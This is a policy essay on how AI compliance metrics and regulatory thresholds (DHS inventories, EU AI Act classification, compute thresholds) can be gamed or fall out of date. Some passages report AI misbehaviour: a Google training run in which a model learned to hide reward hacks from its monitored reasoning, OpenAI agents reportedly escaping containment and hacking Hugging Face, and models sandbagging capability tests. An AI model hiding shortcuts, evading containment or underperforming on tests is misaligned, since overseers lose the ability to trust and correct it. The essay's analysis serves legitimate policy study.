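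In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public can't judge the systems' risks from the entries. Much of this conflict disappears because a field can be completed without being informative. GAO's finding was about whether the information was present, not whether the systems work. Counts of completed reviews, and approval or override rates, are similarly weak evidence of quality.

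Inventory entries can also appear late or be deleted without explanation. DHS documented 13 AI uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. FedScoop reports that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews ran for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. The department also deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that helped airport security staff sort customer queries, and gave no reason, so the public can't tell from the inventory whether DHS still uses the tool.

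Software changes faster than most registers are updated. If a provider updates a benefits model every quarter and the agency tests it once a year, the test result describes the current version for at most three months, but the model's mark on the dashboard stays green for the rest of the year.

### What an average conceals

A single percentage gives every system the same weight, so the benefits model, with its 400 recommendations a day, counts as much as a program that transcribes meetings. Suppose three of the 100 registered systems affect who gets money, and all three are among the five without a compliance mark. The dashboard shows 95%, just as it would if those three were in order and the five unmarked systems all transcribed meetings. The minister would want to know about the first case the same day but could wait to hear about the second.

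Averages can also hide problems within a single system. The benefits model gets eight of its 400 daily recommendations wrong, an error rate of 2%. If six of those eight fall on the 20 applicants with seasonal jobs, the rate is 30% for them and about 0.5% for everyone else. Only a breakdown by group would reveal the difference. In 2024 the White House budget office explicitly told federal agencies to assess whether a system's performance differed between demographic groups. The office's 2025 guidance does not repeat the instruction, EconoTimes reports, though agencies must still include data on protected groups in their impact assessments.

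### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target stops tracking what it measured. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had looked stable broke down once the authorities tried to use them to guide policy.

In the invented region, the share of compliant systems may be a fair measure as long as nobody cares much about it. Coordinators have little reason to mark a system unless they have assessed it, so a rising share probably reflects more assessments. Once the minister starts ranking offices by this share, a coordinator with an unmarked system can spend months assessing it properly, but she can also accept a thinner assessment, or persuade herself that the system isn't really AI and delete it from the inventory. If coordinators delete all five unmarked systems, the dashboard shows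 95 of 95, or 100%.

Honest reporting, by contrast, makes the coordinators look worse. If they track down the 60 missing systems and enter them as "not yet assessed", the figure drops from 95% to 59%, and the minister asks what went wrong. Confirmed coverage stays at 47.5% after either change because the offices still use the same 160 systems. It rises only when somebody assesses more of them or corrects the marks that failed the check.

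The same thing can happen where nobody has a career to protect. Developers train AI models by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model sometimes learns a reward hack, a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can look there for signs of hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

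Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that wording about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining fast.

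The word count was misleading even as a measure of openness. The share of hacks the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%, compared with a 61% drop in wording. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible in this way, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show how often released models hide shortcuts. It does show that a measure can stop tracking what it is meant to measure without anyone intending to deceive.

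### Figures that someone else can reproduce

An office has more difficulty distorting its compliance figure if it does not choose which cases the auditors check. Suppose 19 of a region's 95 compliance marks are wrong. A coordinator who picks 20 for the auditors can pick only correct ones. If the auditors draw 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are correct is less than 1%. They need a fresh draw each year, because offices that know which systems the auditors will check have a reason to tidy up those and neglect the rest.

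It also helps if an outsider can recalculate the figure from the evidence, as GAO could with the 53 risk ratings. In 2025, New York's auditors could not verify the effectiveness of a vendor's claimed bias mitigation, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). ICE's "sufficient monitoring protocols" also give an outsider nothing to recalculate.

Independent figures can also miss risks. GAO worked from documents about each investment, so neither rating would have reflected a risk that nobody had written down. Even accurate figures help only if someone acts on them. GAO had already recommended that the White House budget office improve its oversight of the troubled investments that the ratings identify, but as of October 2026 the office had not acted on the recommendation.

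The larger obstacle is staff time. Testing 20 systems as thoroughly as the benefits model, at 150 hours each, would take 3,000 hours, close to two people's work for a year, so the region can't do it every quarter. It will probably keep publishing the easier-to-produce percentage in between. It could at least print the date and result of the last independent sample beside it, so that the minister knows how much to discount the 95%.

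## How deployments are kept below the line for review

The coordinators in the invented region had overlooked the 60 systems missing from their register. A system can also be missing because its provider decided, rightly or wrongly, that the rule does not apply to it. That decision can save a lot of money, since a system just below the threshold may need only a memo instead of the technical file, tests and trained reviewers required just above it.

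### What a fixed cost does at a line

Suppose crossing the threshold for review costs an organisation a fixed amount C. An organisation that thinks only about money will change its system to stay below the threshold if the change costs less than C, and will otherwise cross it.

Company size is a simple example because employees are easy to count. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50. A hypothetical firm might pay €30,000 a year to comply with them and lose €8,000 in profit for each worker it wants but doesn't hire. If it wants 52 workers, it can stop at 49 and lose €24,000, which is less than the cost of complying. If it wants 53, stopping at 49 would lose it €32,000, so it hires all 53 and complies. Firms with these costs that want 50, 51 or 52 workers therefore all stop at 49. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching".

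To estimate bunching, a researcher counts the firms at each size and fits a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the line. Extending the curve across the line gives the number of firms to expect there without the rule. An invented count might look like this:

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 240 | +140 |
| 50 | 97 | 40 | −57 |
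| 51 | 94 | 47 | −47 |
| 52 | 91 | 55 | −36 |

The 140 extra firms at size 49 match the 140 missing from sizes 50 to 52, which suggests that firms moved down to avoid the line. Another 142 firms stayed at 50 to 52, although the simple model predicts none. Their costs may differ, or their owners may not have heard of the rules.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to model how large and productive they would have been without the rules. It estimates that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% variable tax on labour. An earlier version, using data from 2002 to 2007, put the loss below 1% of GDP if wages were flexible and above 5% if they could not fall. Workers lost the most and small firms gained.

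There is hardly any direct evidence of bunching under AI rules. Most of the European duties do not apply yet, and systems below the line leave little for researchers to count. Most of the lines are also drawn by category, such as "evaluates eligibility for benefits", so researchers cannot look for a cluster just below a number, as they can with firms of 49 employees. The French case is good evidence that lines can distort behaviour at a measurable cost, but it does not show how many AI providers stay below one on purpose. Staying below might be easier for a provider than for a French employer, because a provider writes the description of its own product, while inspectors can check an employer's payroll.

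### Where the lines run in AI law

Some AI rules depend on company size. The Omnibus extended simplified documentation and other relief to "small mid-caps", which EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover under €150 million. Other rules depend on revenue or the computing power used to train a model. A company can get under any such limit by splitting itself or its systems, so the usual remedy is to count related parts together. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company, which the AI Act borrows, already includes the staff of linked companies. A rule about the number of people affected could work the same way. If a welfare agency ran three copies of its benefits model, each handling 4,000 applications a year, the regulator would count them as one system handling 12,000.

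Adding a company's parts together doesn't help if size is the wrong measure. EDRi objects that a mid-sized company can still develop technology for surveillance or exclusion. For example, a firm with 40 employees and no sister companies could sell a benefits model to every region in its country.

The AI Act classifies stand-alone systems as high-risk mainly by the uses listed in Annex III. A product's intended purpose determines whether it serves a listed use, and the provider sets out that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The remedy for a provider describing its product so as to avoid the list is to look at how it presents the product as a whole and how the product affects decisions. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the list by excluding high-risk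 uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them.

Under the draft, the Commission would also classify several AI systems as one if together they influence a decision about a person. A provider could not exempt the benefits model by splitting it into three modules, one to read incomes, one to apply the eligibility rules and one to draft the letter. Only parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed material into the decision could stay exempt.

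In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the software industry association BSA objects to both rules. It argues that a company with a low-risk component could take on the duties for high-risk systems because of what a stranger further down the supply chain builds with it. It also argues that no provider of a general-purpose system can prevent every foreseeable high-risk use.

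The first objection is stronger, since the maker of a document sorter can't see what its customers connect it to. But if component makers never had these duties, one firm could avoid them by selling the three parts of the benefits model separately. The final guidelines could treat parts as a single system when one provider designs them to work together, and otherwise place the duties on whoever combines them. BSA's second objection overstates what the draft requires. The draft asks providers to limit high-risk uses clearly and consistently in their materials, but does not require them to make those uses technically impossible.

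Thresholds based on human involvement are easy to avoid, because an organisation only has to add a person. The European data protection rule on "solely" automated decisions has this weakness. The AI Act avoids part of the problem. According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, and a provider can't exempt a system just by requiring human involvement. The remedy is to judge a system by its effect on the decision, as the EU's highest court did when it considered how strongly a lender relied on a credit score. New York City's law on hiring algorithms leaves more of that judgement to employers.

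Human involvement still matters indirectly under the AI Act, because a provider can cite it as evidence that its tool only prepares a decision. To check that claim, an authority would have to find out how caseworkers use the tool, which it can't learn from the provider's file.

An organisation's role in the supply chain can also exempt it from a rule. An authority might outsource an activity to a private company, or a buyer might put an ordinary product to a high-risk use that its maker never intended. To prevent this, the Act attaches duties to whoever chooses the use. The entries for public authorities also cover private companies acting on their behalf. Under Article 25, a buyer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the welfare agency bought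 a general chatbot and used it to judge applications, the agency would become the provider.

This remedy has limits. In one of the Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so its system falls outside the law-enforcement part of the list.

### Pilots and small updates

Some deployments stay below the line for review because they are described as unfinished. The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 60 limits such tests of high-risk systems to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Without a time limit, an agency could call its benefits model a pilot for years while the model affected thousands of applicants. The provider must also register each test with a summary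 of its plan, and later record whether the test was suspended or ended.

Keeping a system in-house doesn't exempt it from the Act either. The definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, so an agency that builds its own benefits model has a provider's duties.

A provider can't repeat a full review for every minor update, so the test under the Act is whether a change is a "substantial modification". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

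Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an agency's policy requires a new review when the error rate for seasonal workers rises by two percentage points, and each quarterly update adds half a point. Staff will never order a review if they compare each version with the one before it, but they will order one after the fourth update if they compare it with the last reviewed version.

The transitional rule exempts older systems from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. EDRi warns that this also encourages avoidance, because providers can sell systems before those duties start. Under the cost model, the rule could then discourage later improvements. A private lender might keep an old credit-scoring model rather than redesign it to be fairer, because a significant redesign would incur the whole cost C. Public authorities have less reason to avoid redesigns,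 because their older systems must comply by 2030 anyway.

### Judging one's own system under Article 6(3)

The most important line in the AI Act is the one that providers draw for themselves when they exempt a listed system under Article 6(3). The Commission's draft gives examples of what each of the four conditions for an exemption allows and what goes too far:

| Condition | Allowed | Goes too far |
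|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in it | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes on live cases |
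| Preparing an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the case |

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's health, behaviour or economic situation. The benefits model uses applicants' finances to estimate whether they qualify, so it almost certainly profiles them. Calling it a summariser in the sales brochure would not change this. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that describing a system inaccurately will not protect its provider.

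The draft's interpretation of the four conditions is narrow, but a system that meets one of them needs no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk, even though "certain risks might remain". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a tool that puts an applicant's missing documents at the top of the screen is preparing the case or evaluating it. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicted that the exception "could become an essential way to avoid the strict obligations".

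The guidelines may reduce these disagreements, though they are not binding. The Act required the European Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May, and BSA was still asking for changes in September.

Article 6(4) requires a provider that claims the exemption to register the system as well as document its assessment. The Commission tried to remove the registration duty in November 2025. It called registration a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk (proposal reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025), but the provider itself judges whether its system poses such a risk. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change because it would undermine accountability and public trust, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. EDRi argued that without registration, even the authorities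 would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves, and therefore whom to ask for an assessment.

Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It also deletes two items from the entry: the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on and describe the system's purpose.

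Suppose the benefits firm registers its product as a tool that "helps caseworkers prepare applications" and claims the condition for preparatory tasks. A welfare charity reading the entry can't tell whether the tool ever recommends a refusal, or whether any agency in the charity's country can buy it. Under the original law, the firm might have written that "the tool does not suggest outcomes", and any caseworker who used it could have told the charity whether that was true. The authorities lose less information from the change, because they can still request the full assessment.

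### What an authority could learn from the register

The classification rules for listed uses apply only from December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will claim an exemption or how many claims will be wrong. After that, an authority could draw 200 registered exemptions at random and classify the systems itself. If 30 were high-risk, the true share of wrong claims would probably be between 10% and 20%.

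The sample would not show why providers had misclassified systems. To help find out, the authority could also check systems that providers had registered as high-risk. If the mistakes were innocent, some of these systems should belong below the line. If nearly all the mistakes saved providers money, that would suggest cost had influenced the decisions. However, cautious companies may deliberately treat borderline systems as high-risk, which would hide some of the bias.

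The register also has a larger gap, because it covers only providers that accept that their system's use is on the list and then claim an exemption. A provider that wrongly decides its product isn't on the list makes no entry, so the authority wouldn't find the mistake by sampling the register. The authority could look for such products in public agencies' invoices, as the finance staff did in the invented region, though private employers' purchases would be harder to find.

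### Avoidance, evasion and redesign

An organisation can keep a deployment below the line for review in three ways. Avoidance means changing something so that the review rule lawfully no longer applies, while the risk to people stays about the same. Evasion means hiding or misdescribing the facts when the rule does apply. Redesign means removing the risk that the rule addresses.

The benefits firm could do any of these. If it leaves the "refuse" recommendation in the product and calls the product a summariser, it is evading the rule. If it sells the unchanged product to private lenders in November 2027 to beat the deadline, it is avoiding the rule. It could instead remove the recommendation and the eligibility estimate, so that the tool only sorts attachments and finds the relevant legal provisions. Even if the firm does this purely to save money, it will have done what the legislators hoped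 for, because no caseworker will see the word "refuse" before reading the application.

All three leave the firm with a system below the line, so counting the systems clustered just below it can't distinguish them. Even a large cluster could be good news if most of it came from redesign. An investigator would have to compare the product before and after the change and check whether its influence on decisions had fallen.

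The AI Act treats evasion differently from honest error. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider is subject to fines if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements.

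The size of fine needed to deter evasion depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose compliance costs C, and a provider that evades the rule has a probability p of being found out, in which case it must pay both C and a fine F. Evasion then costs p × (C + F) on average. It is more expensive than complying only if

F > C × (1 − p) / p.

If C is €300,000 and authorities catch one evader in five, the fine must exceed €1.2 million to deter evasion. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed €5.7 million. More frequent checks can therefore make a much smaller fine sufficient.

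A provider with a doubtful case may pay no fine, because it can say it made an honest mistake and correct the classification in time. Claiming the exemption then costs only p × C on average, or €60,000 at the higher detection rate, against €300,000 for complying from the start. A provider that looks only at these costs would claim the exemption in every doubtful case. Adapting a finished product may cost more than building it properly, and the provider could lose customers after a public correction. But the incentive to claim the exemption remains, and punishing honest mistakes heavily would also lead providers to put harmless systems through the full procedure.

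Much therefore depends on whether an authority can prove intent. The assessment the provider wrote before the sale is useful evidence. If it describes the eligibility estimate and explains why the provider thought it acceptable, the provider probably made an honest mistake. That is harder to believe if the assessment leaves out an estimate that the technical file describes in detail.

Redesign can also move a risk elsewhere. Once the firm removes the recommendation, caseworkers with 400 applications a day may start pasting them into a free chatbot and asking it who qualifies. If the agency tells them to do this, it probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. If the agency doesn't know, the applicants still face automated recommendations, now from a tool nobody has tested for the job.

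## Training-compute thresholds and what they miss

The lines in the previous section mostly depend on what a system is for. A general-purpose model has no single use to list, so lawmakers in the EU, California and New York rely on training compute instead.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so they can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. A developer can easily estimate the amount of compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

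The usual estimate, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out a correction.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the training text to 20 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the same design above the threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so the longer run would occupy about 1,200 such chips for a year.

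### What depends on 10^25 and 10^26

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

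California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53.

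A developer above both thresholds does not have to report every incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's separate threshold for reporting.

### Four gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to make a model more capable while adding less to the training compute that counts toward a threshold. They analysed the AI Act and a US executive order that is no longer in force, but the state laws still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

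| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a finished model further | 14.4% more compute gives a detectable general improvement | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original run, in one step or several |
| Model reuse | A new model learns from an existing one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its "teacher" was above the line, or make the line 10 times lower |
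| Model expansion | The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the EU line to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Extra computation at use | The model does more work on each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more work per answer replaces about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% threshold for fine-tuning comes from a published formula in which a model's error at predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Reducing the error by 2% therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, and a smaller improvement could be chance. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch disguised retraining without burdening everyone who adapts a model. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. They estimate that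 a 10^26 run costs around $100 million, so 15% would be $15 million, far more than a hobbyist or university group would spend.

Heim and Koessler advised against counting fine-tuning, because it used little compute and too many people did it too often. That advice was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the first stage, used 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use significant compute to generate synthetic data and train models to reason. The Act's recitals already include in the total any compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning before deployment.

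Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a company uses 3 × 10^24 operations to modify the larger model from the example above, that is 25% of the original run. This is enough to count under the 15% rule, but the company does not become a provider under the guidelines. The 15% rule is meant to determine which operations count, while the one-third threshold determines who is responsible for the resulting model.

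Model reuse is harder to deal with. In distillation, the most familiar form, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings ranging from 60% in one set of experiments to a factor of 50 in another, so their factor of 10 is a rough middle figure. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. The rule about teachers would cover that student only if the authority knew the teacher existed. A threshold ten times lower wouldn't depend on that knowledge, but it would cover much smaller developers; six people built Orca, one of the distilled models in the paper.

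Model expansion can put a capable model below the threshold even if the developer counts every operation. If a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch and expansion saves half, the developer truthfully reports 7.5 × 10^24.

Extra computation when a model is used has the largest effect. A model trained with 10^24 operations that does 1,000 times the normal work on each answer may perform like one trained with 10^26. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where far larger increases still help. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would use this to escape regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive. The cost matters less to someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a way into a particular bank's network.

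### Models that nobody designed around the line

A developer that uses one of these techniques to stay under the threshold is avoiding the rule, much like the French firms that stopped at 49 employees. But a threshold can also become obsolete because training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024, an equally capable one would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026. That is well below California's threshold, even if the developer made no attempt to avoid it.

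In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

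The training-compute threshold seems to be becoming obsolete rather than being deliberately avoided. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A company trying to avoid the rule would only need to stop just short of the threshold, not far below it. Anthropic would also gain little from keeping most of its models under 10^26 operations if even one exceeded that number, because one is enough to make the company a frontier developer under California law.

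SB 53 does not count an individual model trained with under 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", so the law does not require its developer to publish a transparency report when releasing it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. If another developer released a strong model without a report, outsiders who didn't know its training compute could not tell whether the developer had broken the law. This would be another case of null compliance, this time among the most capable models in the world. The EU's lower threshold still covers any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

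Counting rules such as the 15% for fine-tuning can reduce avoidance, but they do nothing about a model trained efficiently from scratch. To cover such a model, lawmakers need a lower threshold or another measure. Heim and Koessler write that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while evidence that the models it covers are harmless, or a growing burden on small developers, would be a reason to raise it. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology is to recommend changes every year from 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

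### Is compute still good enough for a first filter?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that using more computation when a model is run "threatens to break this entire approach" of setting thresholds on training compute. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in computation at use is equivalent to multiplying pre-training computation by 10^0.7, or about five. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the normal computation is then equivalent to one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7) = 10^26.8 operations, close to 10^27.

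This nearly matches Pistillo and Villalobos's exchange rate of about two tenfold steps for three. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both papers rely on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. Ord also concedes that many techniques reach a plateau, so most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation might be wasted on a model like GPT-4. He expects developers to keep raising these plateaus and notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

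Ord has a second objection, which would hold even if his exchange rate were wrong. A compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but when a model can use extra computation to answer, the danger depends on how somebody uses it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't know whether a stranger will spend one cent or a thousand dollars on an answer. Ord suggests a possible fix, which is to add a second threshold at perhaps 10^24 for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation, but he admits that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

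Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine, with the choice of safeguards left to later tests. They acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that a filter has to work early and with little effort. Regulators can test a model's abilities only after training and count its users only after release.

They also argue that compute is hard to get around, because using less of it generally means a weaker model. Kaplan's disclosure and Ord's examples both weaken this argument. Regulators still need an early filter, but the case for setting it at 10^26 no longer holds. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, and the regulator can then drop the matter. But if a dangerous model falls below the line, the law may never require anyone to look at it. Because the second error is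 worse, the filter should be set low, provided the regulator can cope with the number of models it catches.

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted only around 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and none known to be above 10^26. They found fewer than 40 organisations that had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

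Steady growth from 20 models to that range implies 25 to 28 models by mid-2025 and roughly 45 to 80 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, slightly ahead of the forecast. These counts depend on outside estimates of training compute, and if other companies' compute has been overestimated as much as Claude's, the true numbers are lower. The forecast for 10^26 now looks especially doubtful because it assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing quickly.

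Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a bigger model, and efficient models would be even more likely to fall below it.

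### Why one better number may not be enough

If compute is a poor measure of ability, regulators could measure something closer to ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a loss of the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

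Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would be stricter than the thresholds in the laws above, which only impose duties on developers who cross them. They would also account for better algorithms, because a model that learns more from the same compute has a lower loss.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks, detailed in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have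 stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3.

The second drawback is that a developer can easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the comic example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text a little worse but could still write excellent code.

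Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss could do harm even if every company obeyed it honestly.

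Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If one system treats a word as a single token and another splits it in two, the second has half the loss per token for the same uncertainty about the word. Measuring loss per character would largely solve this.

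None of this refutes Pachocki, who wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit on loss would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan wants developers to track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

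### Capability tests, company size and combinations

Capability tests are the most direct measure of what lawmakers care about, and they would catch an efficient model regardless of its compute. But they come late, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was partly about long-range autonomy, an ability for which the company had no definitive test.

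A developer could game a capability test by giving the model too little computation. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. Suppose the law covers models that solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 40% with a small compute budget and 60% with a large one. The developer can report the 40% without lying. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the budget itself, or by raising it until the score stops improving. It would have more trouble with a developer that trained its model to do badly on the test, or with a model that recognised the test and underperformed without being trained to.

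Lawmakers could instead regulate based on the company rather than the size of each training run. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At Pistillo and Villalobos's price, a 10^26 run would cost about 1% of that. Much of the money presumably goes on serving customers, but a company with such a budget is clearly not a small developer, even if its individual runs are efficient.

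A revenue test misses a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell. A test based on research compute would include it, but it would also give the laboratory a reason to call its research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would withstand such relabelling. They note that counting all of a company's work would be the most robust option, but they want to leave room for safety research and outside access, so they exclude some activities and count doubtful ones as capabilities work.

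Someone would also have to check the compute accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would matter a great deal here because it dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

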